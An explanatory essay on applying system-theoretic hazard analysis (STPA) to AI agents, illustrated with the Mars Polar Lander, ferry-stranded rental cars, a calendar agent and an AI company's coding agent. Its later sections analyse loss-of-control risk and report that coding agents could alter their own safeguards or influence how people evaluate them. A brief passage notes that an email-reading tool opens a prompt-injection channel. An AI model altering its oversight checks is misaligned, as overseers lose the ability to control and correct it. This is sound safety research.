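# System-theoretic hazard analysis for AI agents, and whether it can find effects the agent cannot represent

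## Accidents in which no part fails

In hazard analysis, safety engineers try to work out, before a system goes into use, how it could cause harm. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the theory in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. Engineers use STPA on aircraft, cars and power plants, and some researchers now apply it to machine learning and AI agents. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018).

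The theory holds that a system can cause harm even when every part works as specified. STPA is easiest to understand by contrast with older methods of hazard analysis, which look mainly for parts that break.

### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis works from the bottom up. Analysts list the components of a system and the ways each one can fail, such as a valve sticking open, sticking shut or leaking. They then trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system, and often assign it a probability. A common variant also ranks the failures by criticality, so that effort goes to those that could cause a serious loss.

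Fault tree analysis runs in the other direction. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed it in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analysts place one undesired event at the top of a diagram, ask what could bring it about, and put the same question to each answer until they reach basic events such as the failure of a single switch. Logic gates join the levels. Under an OR gate any one of the lower events is enough to produce the higher one; under an AND gate all of them must occur. If the basic events are independent, their probabilities combine by simple rules:

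- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Suppose a tank bursts only if its pressure regulator and its relief valve both fail, and each fails in one year out of a thousand. The AND gate in a fault tree multiplies the two probabilities, which gives one burst in a million years. But if hard frost causes every failure and always disables both devices together, the tank bursts once in a thousand years. Practitioners know about common causes of this kind and can add them to the tree if someone has thought of them.

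Leveson and Thomas describe a lithium-ion aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for drawing smoke out through a set of valves. The same battery malfunction that caused the smoke also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move.

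Both methods take a system apart, study the pieces and add up the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the pieces operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and have no feedback loops among them, and if their interactions can be examined two at a time. Calculating a probability also requires failures to occur at random and at a steady rate. Worn bearings roughly meet this condition, but software does not, because a program with a wrong rule does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions arise. Thomas (2024) adds in *STPA Introduction* that a chain of failures consists by definition of departures from specified behaviour, so it leaves out harmful behaviour that was specified.

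Leveson and Thomas grant that the older methods' assumptions were true, or close enough, for the electromechanical systems engineers used to build. They object to applying those assumptions to systems in which software connects many parts to one another.

### The lander and the ferry

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no telemetry during the descent, so the cause of its loss can't be known for certain. A review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines had almost certainly shut down too early.

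Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so the software was designed to cut them as soon as one leg signalled contact. It read every sensor 100 times a second and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. About 1,500 metres up, the legs swung out into their landing position, and the jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal. In most of the tests that JPL reviewed, this signal lasted long enough to produce two positive readings. The software stored the result as a touchdown and contained no instruction to clear it.

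About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software began to act on the stored sensor data. It first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. The jolt had ended, so the sensors read correctly and all of them passed. The stored value still indicated a touchdown, so the software shut down the engines, and the lander fell and hit the surface at over 20 metres per second.

Thomas presents this as an accident in which no component failed, since the vibration was within the design limits, the sensors sent their signal, and the computer stopped the engines as specified. But the requirements for the whole spacecraft forbade any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40. JPL found that engineers left this rule out when they turned the spacecraft's requirements into a specification for the software. The programmers therefore met their own specification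 but violated the spacecraft's requirements, and nobody tested for the missing rule. Starting to read the sensors early was also a spacecraft requirement, based on a lesson from earlier missions, though Leveson and Thomas suggest that the software engineers chose to do it to even out the load on the processor. The result can fairly be called a software error, but no part broke, and a table of component failures would have had no obvious row for it.

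Fault trees partly succeeded in this case. In response to the loss of a sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, that September, more than 50 senior JPL engineers had drawn up a fault tree for the landing that included a premature touchdown signal. JPL reports that the contractor's account of the software and its testing left the engineers with no concerns. They had used the older method to identify the event, but they did not understand how parts that looked sound would combine to produce it. After the accident, the board asked for more system-level fault trees, or something similar, in future projects.

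The knowledge they needed existed inside the project. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal. Two weeks later, a group reviewed the touchdown code without considering the signal, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the meeting. A full test in 1998 might have caught the problem, but the sensors were miswired, and the technicians did not deploy the legs again after fixing the wiring. Nobody found the flaw until a test engineer working on the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

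The second accident hurt nobody. In coastal Washington state, where car ferries connect the islands and shores, a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. This rule is sensible on land, where a car moving that way is probably being towed by a thief. But drivers on a ferry switch off their engines while the ship carries their cars, so the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing. According to Leveson and Thomas, the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them. They name neither the company nor the year, but the story matches one about BMW's ReachNow car-sharing service, whose cars were getting stuck on the ferries in 2017. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the company advised customers to keep the cars off the ferries while it worked on the problem.

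In 2020 another company, the car-sharing service GIG, had the same problem for a different reason. Its cars had an anti-theft mechanism that activated if someone left a car unlocked with the ignition off. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the ferry operator was asking drivers to stay in their vehicles. A GIG customer did so, switched off the engine without locking the doors, and could not restart the car. The stalled car kept 15 or 20 other vehicles from boarding. Fixing the first company's motion rule would not have prevented this. In both cases the device followed its rule exactly, the ferry ran normally, and the driver behaved as drivers usually do on a ferry.

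### Safety as a problem of control

STAMP starts from the idea that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from the way the parts of a system interact. Inspecting a rental car on its own will not show whether it can block a ferry. Leveson and Thomas reason that if harm can arise from interactions, preventing it means keeping both the parts and their interactions within limits, which makes safety a matter of control. Their example is air traffic control, which exists to keep aircraft apart. If every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft might try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon, even with each of them in perfect working order.

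The basic unit of the theory is the control loop, which has five elements:

- The **controller** is whoever or whatever makes the decisions: a pilot, a company, a program.
- A **control action** is a command that the controller issues.
- The **controlled process** is what the command is meant to affect.
- **Feedback** is the information that comes back from the process.
- The **process model** is the controller's set of beliefs about the state of the process, which feedback helps to keep up to date and on which the next decision rests.

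A human controller's process model is a mental picture, while a simple program's "belief" is just a stored value. On the lander, the software was the controller, the shutdown command was the control action, the descending craft was the controlled process, and the leg sensors supplied the feedback. The relevant part of the process model was a true-or-false entry for each leg, and one of these entries was probably wrong for the last minute of the flight.

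A control loop can also go wrong because feedback is missing. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the rudder pedals in a flight simulator, though the same pedals held up in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots pressed the brakes longer and harder than necessary. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the simulator's software so that pilots can feel the stop, since stronger pedals would have treated only the symptom.

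Thomas takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby four conditions that a controller must meet. It needs a goal, some means of affecting the process, some means of finding out what state the process is in, and a model of that process. In STAMP an accident occurs because a condition of this sort did not hold somewhere in the system, and "somewhere" covers a great deal. Leveson and Thomas count design features, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture as forms of control, and they treat the older chain of failures as a special case. A theory so wide will fit nearly any accident after the fact. Its value therefore depends on whether it helps analysts to find hazards beforehand, and that is the job of STPA, which has four steps:

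1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, where the boundary of the system lies, and which states of the system, called hazards, would lead to those losses in the worst surroundings.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with control actions running down and feedback running up.
3. For each control action they look for the contexts in which giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong duration would lead to a hazard.
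4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how such an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could go wrong in the execution.

### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans and acts through tools such as email, databases or a command line. The language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs an ordinary program wrapped around it to act.

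Suppose a company wants an agent to resolve conflicts in its employees' calendars. The agent has three tools: one lists the events in a person's calendar, another moves an event to a new time, and a third sends an email. The developers write a short description of each tool, giving its name, its purpose and the details it needs, such as the event and the new hour. A program surrounding the model passes it these descriptions along with the user's request. A tool call is a request for a tool, in an agreed format, in the model's output. The surrounding program runs the matching software with whatever permissions the company has granted and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another call or gives the user a final answer.

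This is a control loop. The agent is the controller, the call to move a meeting is a control action, and the calendar and the people who follow it are the controlled process. The feedback is the text the tools return, which may be only a single line of confirmation after a successful move.

Some consequences of an action never enter such a loop. An effect outside the agent's model is a consequence of the agent's action that its process model has no variable for, or no means of learning about. The anti-theft device illustrates the first case. It registered whether the engine was running and whether the car was moving, but it had no variable for a ferry, a ramp or a queue of drivers waiting behind, so better sensors for speed or ignition would not have helped.

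A language model, by contrast, can write at length about ferries. It more often has difficulty with the second half of the definition. Suppose the calendar agent moves a meeting from two o'clock to four, and a deaf participant had booked a sign-language interpreter for two by telephone. The model may well be able to reason about interpreters in general, but the booking is not in any calendar, no tool returns it, and the confirmation of the move looks the same whether or not the booking exists.

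An agent cannot reliably guard against this kind of effect by checking its own work, because the check would use the same process model. Protection has to come from people who can see more than the agent can, and the obvious candidates are the designers and safety engineers who analyse the system before release. Can their analysis cover effects that the deployed agent cannot represent?

The two accidents point to different answers. On the lander project, somebody had already seen the false signal in a sensor test. A method that made the engineers ask what the touchdown entry depended on, and when that evidence could mislead, had a fair chance of leading them to connect the test result to the code. The rental company's engineers apparently had no such test result. Anyone in Seattle could see the ferries, but the engineers weren't thinking about them when they designed a lock. A deckhand who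 watched the 2020 breakdown told GeekWire that the people who write such programs face "things happening that they can't imagine". In a case like that, the analysis helps only if one of its steps leads somebody to consider ferries.

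## Deciding which losses count and where the system ends

The first step of STPA is the one most likely to make somebody think of ferries, because it begins with people and what they stand to lose. The analysts list the stakeholders, meaning everyone with something at stake in the system, and ask what each of them values. They then turn each value into a loss, which Leveson and Thomas define as any outcome a stakeholder finds unacceptable. If a town values its electricity supply, for example, the matching loss is a loss of power generation. Losses include deaths, injuries, pollution, leaked information and a failed mission.

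A loss can involve things the designers do not control, and it counts if at least one stakeholder finds it unacceptable. Its description should not mention a component or a cause, which rules out "brake failure" but allows "injury to passengers". Analysts should record any loss they deliberately leave out.

### The calendar agent's losses

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this step to the calendar agent. In their version, the agent looks for conflicts whenever its user edits a calendar. It has three tools, `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`, and `update_event` can change any detail of an event, not only its time. A fixed rule could also move meetings, but conflicts often have several reasonable solutions, and an agent can negotiate one by email.

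In the paper's example, a user enters an appointment for the next day, from noon to one, to be treated for a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent suggests moving the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment. No one attacks the system, and every tool works as intended.

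To anticipate such problems, Doshi and colleagues list direct stakeholders, such as the user, and indirect ones, such as the other people at the meeting. They write down what each group values, then turn each value into the loss of it. The first two rows below are theirs. The other two apply their method to the deaf attendee and the interpreter booked by telephone.

| Stakeholder | Value | Loss |
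|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | L-1: Private information leaks |
| Other attendees | Timely news of changes | L-2: News of a change arrives late |
| Deaf attendee | Being able to follow the meeting | L-3: The attendee cannot take part |
| Interpreter | Work at the agreed hour | L-4: The interpreter makes a wasted journey |

The analysts can include the interpreter in this table because they do not build it from the agent's data. An analyst who starts by asking who could be worse off after a meeting moves can think of the interpreter without a record of the booking. Starting from the components would make this harder, because someone who asks how the email tool might fail will think of undelivered messages long before interpreters.

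There is some evidence that it is worth looking for harm to people other than the user. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system. The proportion may be quite different for office agents, because malicious use was a common cause of these incidents, and people who misuse a system usually mean to harm somebody else. Li and colleagues also warn of reporting bias, and they cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI more broadly, in which the great majority of victims were the people using the system. These figures don't predict how many outsiders a particular agent will affect.

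The result of that search depends on who takes part. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) write in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* that safety engineers usually consult insiders such as designers, managers and operators. They studied Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible. They mapped the system, mainly from the city's public register of algorithms, and asked six people to add what was missing: two municipal employees, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations.

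One of the ombudsman's staff suggested that a check against official records might fail because the data was outdated. The researchers developed this into a scenario in which a caseworker trusts the program's advice and wrongly denies someone benefits. A legal adviser from a civil society group observed that the register stressed the caseworker's final say but could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide.

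De Troya and colleagues conclude that the participants revealed hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone. But the register is a short public notice, so it is easy to find hazards it doesn't show. The program's developers did not take part and may have known about some of these problems already, so the study shows that outsiders can contribute to a hazard analysis, but not that insiders would have missed what they contributed. No benefit claimants took part either, and the ombudsman's staff, who deal with claimants' complaints, added the least to the map. One staff member called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work.

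### From losses to hazards and constraints

After identifying the losses, the analysts look for hazards, which are system states that will lead to those losses under worst-case conditions in the environment. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The release is the hazard because engineers can control it, unlike the wind.

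This definition could have helped the rental company whose cars disabled themselves on ferries. Its engineers might have written down the hazard "a car cannot move when its rightful driver needs to move it" without thinking of ferries. They would then have had to ask where such a car could do the most harm. Obvious answers include a level crossing and, in Seattle, a ferry. But they would first have had to recognize a disabled car as a hazard, even though the device was designed to disable cars.

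Leveson and Thomas give several rules for wording a hazard:

- It describes the system as a whole. "Engine failure" and "operator is distracted" are possible causes of hazards, and the analysts look for causes later.
- It states the dangerous condition. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular, while "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" gives engineers something to prevent.
- It describes a state that the system never needs to be in. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flying is what it is for.
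- It concerns something that designers or operators can influence.

They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, since it is hard to see what is missing from a long one. Each hazard carries the labels of the losses it could lead to. The analysts then invert it to get a system-level safety constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. For the calendar agent, the result might look like this:

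| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The scheduling system reveals private information to someone its owner has not chosen to tell | L-1 | It must reveal private information only to people its owner has chosen to tell |
| H-2: The scheduling system leaves attendees with an out-of-date meeting time | L-2 | It must inform attendees of a change early enough for them to act on it |
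| H-3: The scheduling system puts a meeting and the support arranged for it at different times | L-3, L-4 | It must keep a meeting and the support arranged for it at the same time |

Constraints can also cover what happens if prevention fails. For example, if a meeting and its interpreter end up scheduled for different times, somebody must find out before the meeting starts and correct it. At this stage the constraint shouldn't specify a solution, such as a new field in the calendar, because that could lead the analysts to overlook a better one.

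H-1 shows why the rule against naming components is useful. Doshi and colleagues go straight from losses to behaviours that could cause them, such as putting private information in an email, and their privacy requirement covers only notification emails. But the agent can also change the details of an event, so it could write the reason for the move into the meeting's description, where the other attendees would see it. An analyst who names email in the hazard may never check the description.

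### Drawing the boundary

To write hazards about "the system", the analysts have to decide what belongs to it. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. For the calendar agent, these would be the language model, the program around it, the tools, the permissions and the company's rules for using them. The interpreter would be outside the system.

Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that if the system boundary is too small, it leaves out things the designers are responsible for, and nobody deals with the risks they pose. If it is too big, the designers have to answer for risks they cannot control. A boundary around the language model alone would leave out the company's decision to let the agent send emails without approval. A boundary that included the interpreting agency would require the designers to ensure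 that an interpreter was free at four o'clock.

A wide scope also produces many losses and hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, deliberately looking beyond the usual boundary. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and trail management organisations. They derived 145 losses and 1,159 hazards from these stakeholders, then merged the hazards into 50, which is still at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend.

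Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, so the hardest part is now deciding which ones matter. One of the 50 was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without the analysis. But the three hazards they designed safeguards for were weak personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They were demonstrating a method and did not try to deal with all 50. Even so, their example shows that a hazard to outsiders can be listed and still get no safeguard. Stricter wording would also have shortened the list. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, while the dangerous state is presumably that faults go unnoticed.

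A broad task also makes it harder to decide whose losses count. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with one specific task because they find it difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. An assistant that can browse the web, spend money and write to anybody could affect almost anyone, so its analysts would have no obvious place to stop listing stakeholders.

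Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, deliberately chose a narrow scope. They analysed a coding agent that a leading AI company uses on its own software. They were concerned that people might become unable to halt or reverse the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They drew the boundary around the company and counted only its developers and executives as stakeholders. This gave them six losses, which do not include loss of life but cover intellectual property, ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

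They acknowledge that this "appears to understate the stakes", but argue that society is a higher-level stakeholder that the company affects through its outputs. They think mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements".

That is a good argument for putting the boundary at the company, whose staff cannot redesign the society around it, but a weaker one for leaving society's losses off the list. The nuclear plant's analysis draws the boundary at the plant and still counts deaths in the nearby city. Adding society's losses might not have changed the hazards much. One of the eight hazards Carlucci and colleagues identify is that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities, and that mismatch could hurt outsiders as easily as the company.

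The omission would affect priorities more. Analysts can rank hazards by the losses they lead to, and on this list an injury to an outsider matters only if it also damages something the company values, such as its reputation, revenue or legal standing. An injury that nobody traced back to the company might not count at all. Carlucci and colleagues state the exclusion openly, so a regulator could add the missing losses to their analysis. They also accept that other analysts would draw different boundaries and find different hazards, and they say such methods make these judgements auditable but do not eliminate them.

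### Leaving out the interpreter

Analysts can easily overlook the interpreter, because the meeting invitation doesn't mention one. They can also overlook the deaf attendee by treating that person only as part of the larger group of attendees, whose only listed value is timely news. If they miss both people, the list of losses will not include L-3 and L-4. H-3 then doesn't lead to any listed loss, so the analysts drop it and its constraint too.

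The gap affects the later steps too. When the analysts draw the control structure, they have no reason to ask how the agent could learn of arrangements that people make by telephone. When they examine moving a meeting, they check whether it could reveal private information or leave attendees with the wrong time. A move from two o'clock to four passes both checks if the agent promptly emails the attendees and reveals nothing private. The analysts therefore find nothing unsafe about the move and write no loss scenario for it.

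An agent built on this analysis could meet every requirement and still cause the loss. Prompt notice helps, because the deaf attendee would receive the email and might manage to rebook. But the interpreter may have another job at four or already be on the way.

If the analysts remember the deaf attendee, they can easily find a remedy. Before moving a meeting, the agent could email the attendees to ask whether anyone has made arrangements that depend on the old time. It would not need to know that the interpreter exists. The same question would also uncover a train ticket or a babysitter, so the analysts need to think of only one such arrangement and then word the hazard broadly enough to include the rest.

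The analysts can still correct the list later, since Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as iterative and expect later steps to reveal new hazards. But those steps test the system's actions against the hazards already on the list, so they are better suited to finding new ways of harming known stakeholders than to finding new stakeholders. Showing the list to people outside the project would be a better way to find who was left out. A deaf employee, for example, would probably notice the missing interpreter.

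## Drawing the control structure around a model or an agent

Suppose a deaf employee does read the list of losses and points out the missing interpreter. The analysts then keep H-3, the hazard that a meeting and the support arranged for it can end up at different times. In the second step of STPA, they draw the control structure to work out who or what has to keep the meeting and its support scheduled together.

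### What goes into the diagram

The boxes in the diagram are controllers and controlled processes. Leveson and Thomas arrange them so that each box has authority over the boxes directly below it. Arrows show control actions and feedback, and horizontal arrows can show other information, such as messages between two controllers of equal rank. A box can be both a controller and a controlled process. For example, an aircraft's automation controls the brakes and takes commands from the pilots.

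An arrow means only that the designers have provided a way to send something. The arrow from air traffic control to the pilots does not imply that the radio works, that the instruction is right or that the pilots will follow it. This convention suits language models, which Hong and colleagues treat as unreliable components because they may fail to follow instructions. A developer's standing instructions to a model can appear as a control action without anyone assuming that the model will comply.

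It is not always obvious who controls whom. If pilots declare an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but Leveson and Thomas still count the declaration as feedback, because pilots have no authority over air traffic control. They add that confusing commands with feedback rarely matters much, because the analysts later consider both missing commands and missing feedback and so reach the same scenario either way.

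Analysts also need to write an entry for each controller, which they can derive in a fixed order. They start from the safety constraints and give each controller its responsibilities. From these they work out which control actions it needs, then what information it needs to choose among them (its process model), and finally what feedback could provide that information. An aircraft's brake controller, for example, is responsible for preventing skids. It does this by pulsing the brakes, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, and the feedback it needs for that is wheel speed.

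Sometimes this reasoning reveals something the controller must know but can't find out. Drawing the diagram can also expose feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part without noticing.

A control structure usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as which things stand next to each other. This is a limitation in the ferry case, where the stalled car caused trouble because it was parked in front of others. A diagram of the rental company, the anti-theft device, the car and the driver would have no arrow showing that the car blocked the ones behind it. The analysts would have to include the queue when they define the losses and hazards in the first step.

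### The people behind a trained model

The control structure of a machine-learning system includes the people who build the model as well as those who use it. Developers choose the data, the training method and the tests, but they do not directly set what the model learns. A diagram that included only the model would therefore leave out most of the places where people can intervene.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) was an early attempt to draw such control structures. It covers three systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It divides each system's development and use into three parts, with a diagram for each part.

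In the diagram for the sepsis model's data, the controllers are the hospital's database manager and the teams that collect and process the data, and the controlled process is the dataset. Later in development, the developers act on the model through choices such as the learning algorithm and get feedback from evaluation results. A poor choice of test therefore appears in the diagram as a feedback problem, much like a faulty sensor on a machine.

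In all three systems, nothing connected the developers who trained the model to the group that collected the data. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier for its own reasons, and that group may never learn what went wrong with the model. An audit of only the dataset or only the model would not show that this connection is missing.

Rismani and colleagues also found that a component's role can depend on the rules around it. The sepsis model normally advises a doctor, who decides what to do. They argue that if the hospital requires doctors to use the model's warnings, the model in effect becomes a controller of the doctor. Under Leveson and Thomas's test of authority, placing the hospital's management above the doctor and keeping the alarm as feedback would be more accurate. That version also shows who could withdraw the rule. Both versions point to the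 same danger, a false alarm that a doctor feels unable to ignore.

The insulin program comes closest to an agent because it sets doses without waiting for a person to approve them, but it has only one kind of action and one patient. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that none of their cases involves agentic AI, and that the language of control and feedback is poorly suited to describing collaboration and social influence.

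Some systems have hardly any control structure to draw. Hong and colleagues' chatbot for hiking trails had only its developers' instructions and ChatGPT's built-in safeguards, so the researchers used the second step to invent controllers. They used GPT-4o to generate 10 to 15 designs for each hazard, then selected, changed and merged some of them. In the resulting diagram, data scientists act on the chatbot by switching to another version of the language model or rewriting its instructions.

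The new design included a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. On further analysis, Hong and colleagues realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at it regularly. They proposed automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms, and a person to check in with the dashboard's operator every month. This is an illustration and not a tested design, but engineers can easily make the same mistake of building a feedback channel and forgetting to include a controller that receives the feedback.

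### The calendar agent's control structure

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be a controller and a controlled process at once. The calendar agent is a simple example. Doshi and colleagues derive requirements from losses without drawing a control structure, but their description of the agent includes most of the information needed to draw one.

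Suppose the company's IT team is at the top of the control structure. It chooses the agent's tools, sets its permissions and writes its standing instructions. The user is at the next level down and accepts or rejects the agent's proposals. The agent is below the user and acts through `update_event` and `send_email`. Its feedback is whatever its tools return. The calendar and the attendees who plan their day by it are at the bottom.

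The entries for these controllers might look like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | Control action | What it must know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT team | Limit the agent to the access it needs | Grant or withdraw tools and permissions | How the agent uses its access | Logs of tool calls, if someone reads them |
| User | Reject harmful changes | Approve or refuse a proposal | How the change would affect others | The agent's description of the change |
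| Agent | Keep private information private (H-1) | Choose the wording of emails and event details | What is private, and from whom | Event titles and details |
| Agent | Tell attendees about changes in time (H-2) | Send an email | Who is attending and who has heard | Guest list; confirmation that the email was sent |
| Agent | Keep a meeting and its support together (H-3) | Move the event | Whether anyone has arranged something for the old time | None |

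The last row covers the interpreter, although the analysts did not need to know about any booking. They asked what the agent would have to know to meet its responsibility, looked for a source of that knowledge and found none. This is the most direct way STPA can reveal an effect outside the agent's model, but it works only because H-3 was on the list.

The user's row has a similar weakness. The user knows about the change mainly from the agent's description, so asking for approval may not put a better-informed person in charge. A user who has never heard of the interpreter will approve the move as readily as the agent proposed it.

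The diagram shows a problem with the obvious remedy, which was for the agent to ask attendees whether anything depended on the old time. The agent can send that question but can't receive the answer, because none of its three tools reads incoming email. Doshi and colleagues imagine the agent negotiating by email, which would require the same missing channel. The designers could add a tool for reading replies, or have the replies go to the user, who would then make the decision. Adding the tool would also let anyone who writes to the agent put text into its input, so the analysts would have to examine the new arrow in the diagram as well.

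If Bob has a calendar agent too, both agents have authority over the same meeting. The other agent moves it to three o'clock, which conflicts with Bob's calendar, so Bob's agent moves it again. Leveson and Thomas note that parallel controllers can act quickly but may make wrong assumptions about each other. Here, neither agent can find out why the other moved the meeting.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

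The coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues analysed is more powerful. Their control structure for it has four boxes: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer, the coding agent and the company's codebase. They list seven control actions:

- The oversight team can shut down a running copy of the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model.
- The engineer can also shut it down, send it instructions and change its permissions.
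- The agent can write code and run commands on a computer.

None of the seven actions on the list is directed at the engineer, although Carlucci and colleagues describe the engineer as a controlled process as well as a controller. If the oversight team notices that an engineer has given the agent far too much access, the list lets the team stop the agent but not reduce the access or tell the engineer to do so. A real company would presumably have some way of doing both, and an analyst there should add the missing arrow to the diagram.

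Carlucci and colleagues kept the diagram to four boxes because they judged that a full model of code review, monitoring, access control and incident response would be too dense for an exploratory study. In a separate analysis of the same imagined company, they counted fifteen controllers: five AI systems that monitor or check the agent's work, four pieces of infrastructure, and six human roles. The human roles include a reviewer who checks code before it enters the shared codebase. This reviewer has no box in the four-box diagram, although the review is one of the main checks between the agent and the code.

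Coding agents also complicate the control hierarchy. Carlucci and colleagues report, from AI companies' own publications, that internal agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards and could try to change it. The agent is then below the safeguard in the hierarchy but able to alter it. Analysts can draw the safeguard twice, once as a controller of the agent and once as part of the software the agent can edit. Leaving out the second box would hide a hazard that Carlucci and colleagues list, in which the AI system influences the tools or criteria that people use to evaluate it.

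### Missing names in published safety frameworks

The fifteen controllers come from a different method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Cody Fleming developed in a 2015 thesis at MIT. STECA starts from a document that describes how people intend to operate a system, often before anyone has built it. Analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether each safety responsibility is assigned, and whether the controllers can coordinate.

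AI companies do not publish a document of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic company. They combined the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with laws such as California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models. They then turned this description into 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. They marked an entry absent if the sources neither stated nor implied it.

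They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The sources give a fairly detailed account of monitoring and access controls, where most of the open questions concern numbers, such as whether a delay of about 30 minutes before human review is short enough. They contain much less about who makes and maintains the rules. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model can use
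- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and producing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model if confidence in it drops far enough
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent

The automatic safeguards have the same problem. The sources describe software that blocks certain commands or confines the agent to a restricted environment, but Carlucci and colleagues could not identify who writes the rules it enforces. If no one has that role, no one is responsible for noticing when a series of small exceptions has together weakened the rules.

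They also report an imbalance in authority over deployment. An executive-level safety officer can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart with authority to reduce a deployment. However, another row of their table gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling up. This leaves a narrower but still important gap, because the sources do not establish who can pull back a model already in use. The feedback channel is also absent for both of the officer's powers, so even where the public can identify the controller, it cannot tell what information that person uses to make decisions.

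The companies may have these people, such as an employee who reports incidents, without publishing their roles. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this and treat each absence as a reason to ask for disclosure. Their case is strongest for the risk assessments and incident reports, since the law requires them and outsiders have good reason to check that someone is responsible. In a second stage, they compare the requirements with evidence such as research on monitoring and whistleblowers' accounts, and turn each requirement they cannot settle into a specific question for the companies.

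Using a composite company may also cause the method to understate the gaps at any particular company. If one developer names the person responsible for a task and another does not, the combined description can make the task look covered at both.

Carlucci and colleagues feared there would be too little public information to use any of their methods, but they found enough to draw a plausible control structure. However, a structure drawn from public documents describes how work is supposed to happen. Without access to the company's records and staff, an analyst cannot tell whether a reviewer reads the alerts or whether a command to stop an agent would arrive in time.

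### Structures that change while the agent runs

All these diagrams show a fixed set of components, but an agent can acquire new ones. Doshi and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, makes it easy to add tools whose interactions are hard to anticipate. Some developers envision agents that find tools for themselves. If the calendar agent gains a tool for booking rooms, its decisions begin to affect caterers, receptionists and people who wanted the same room, none of whom the analysts considered when they listed the losses.

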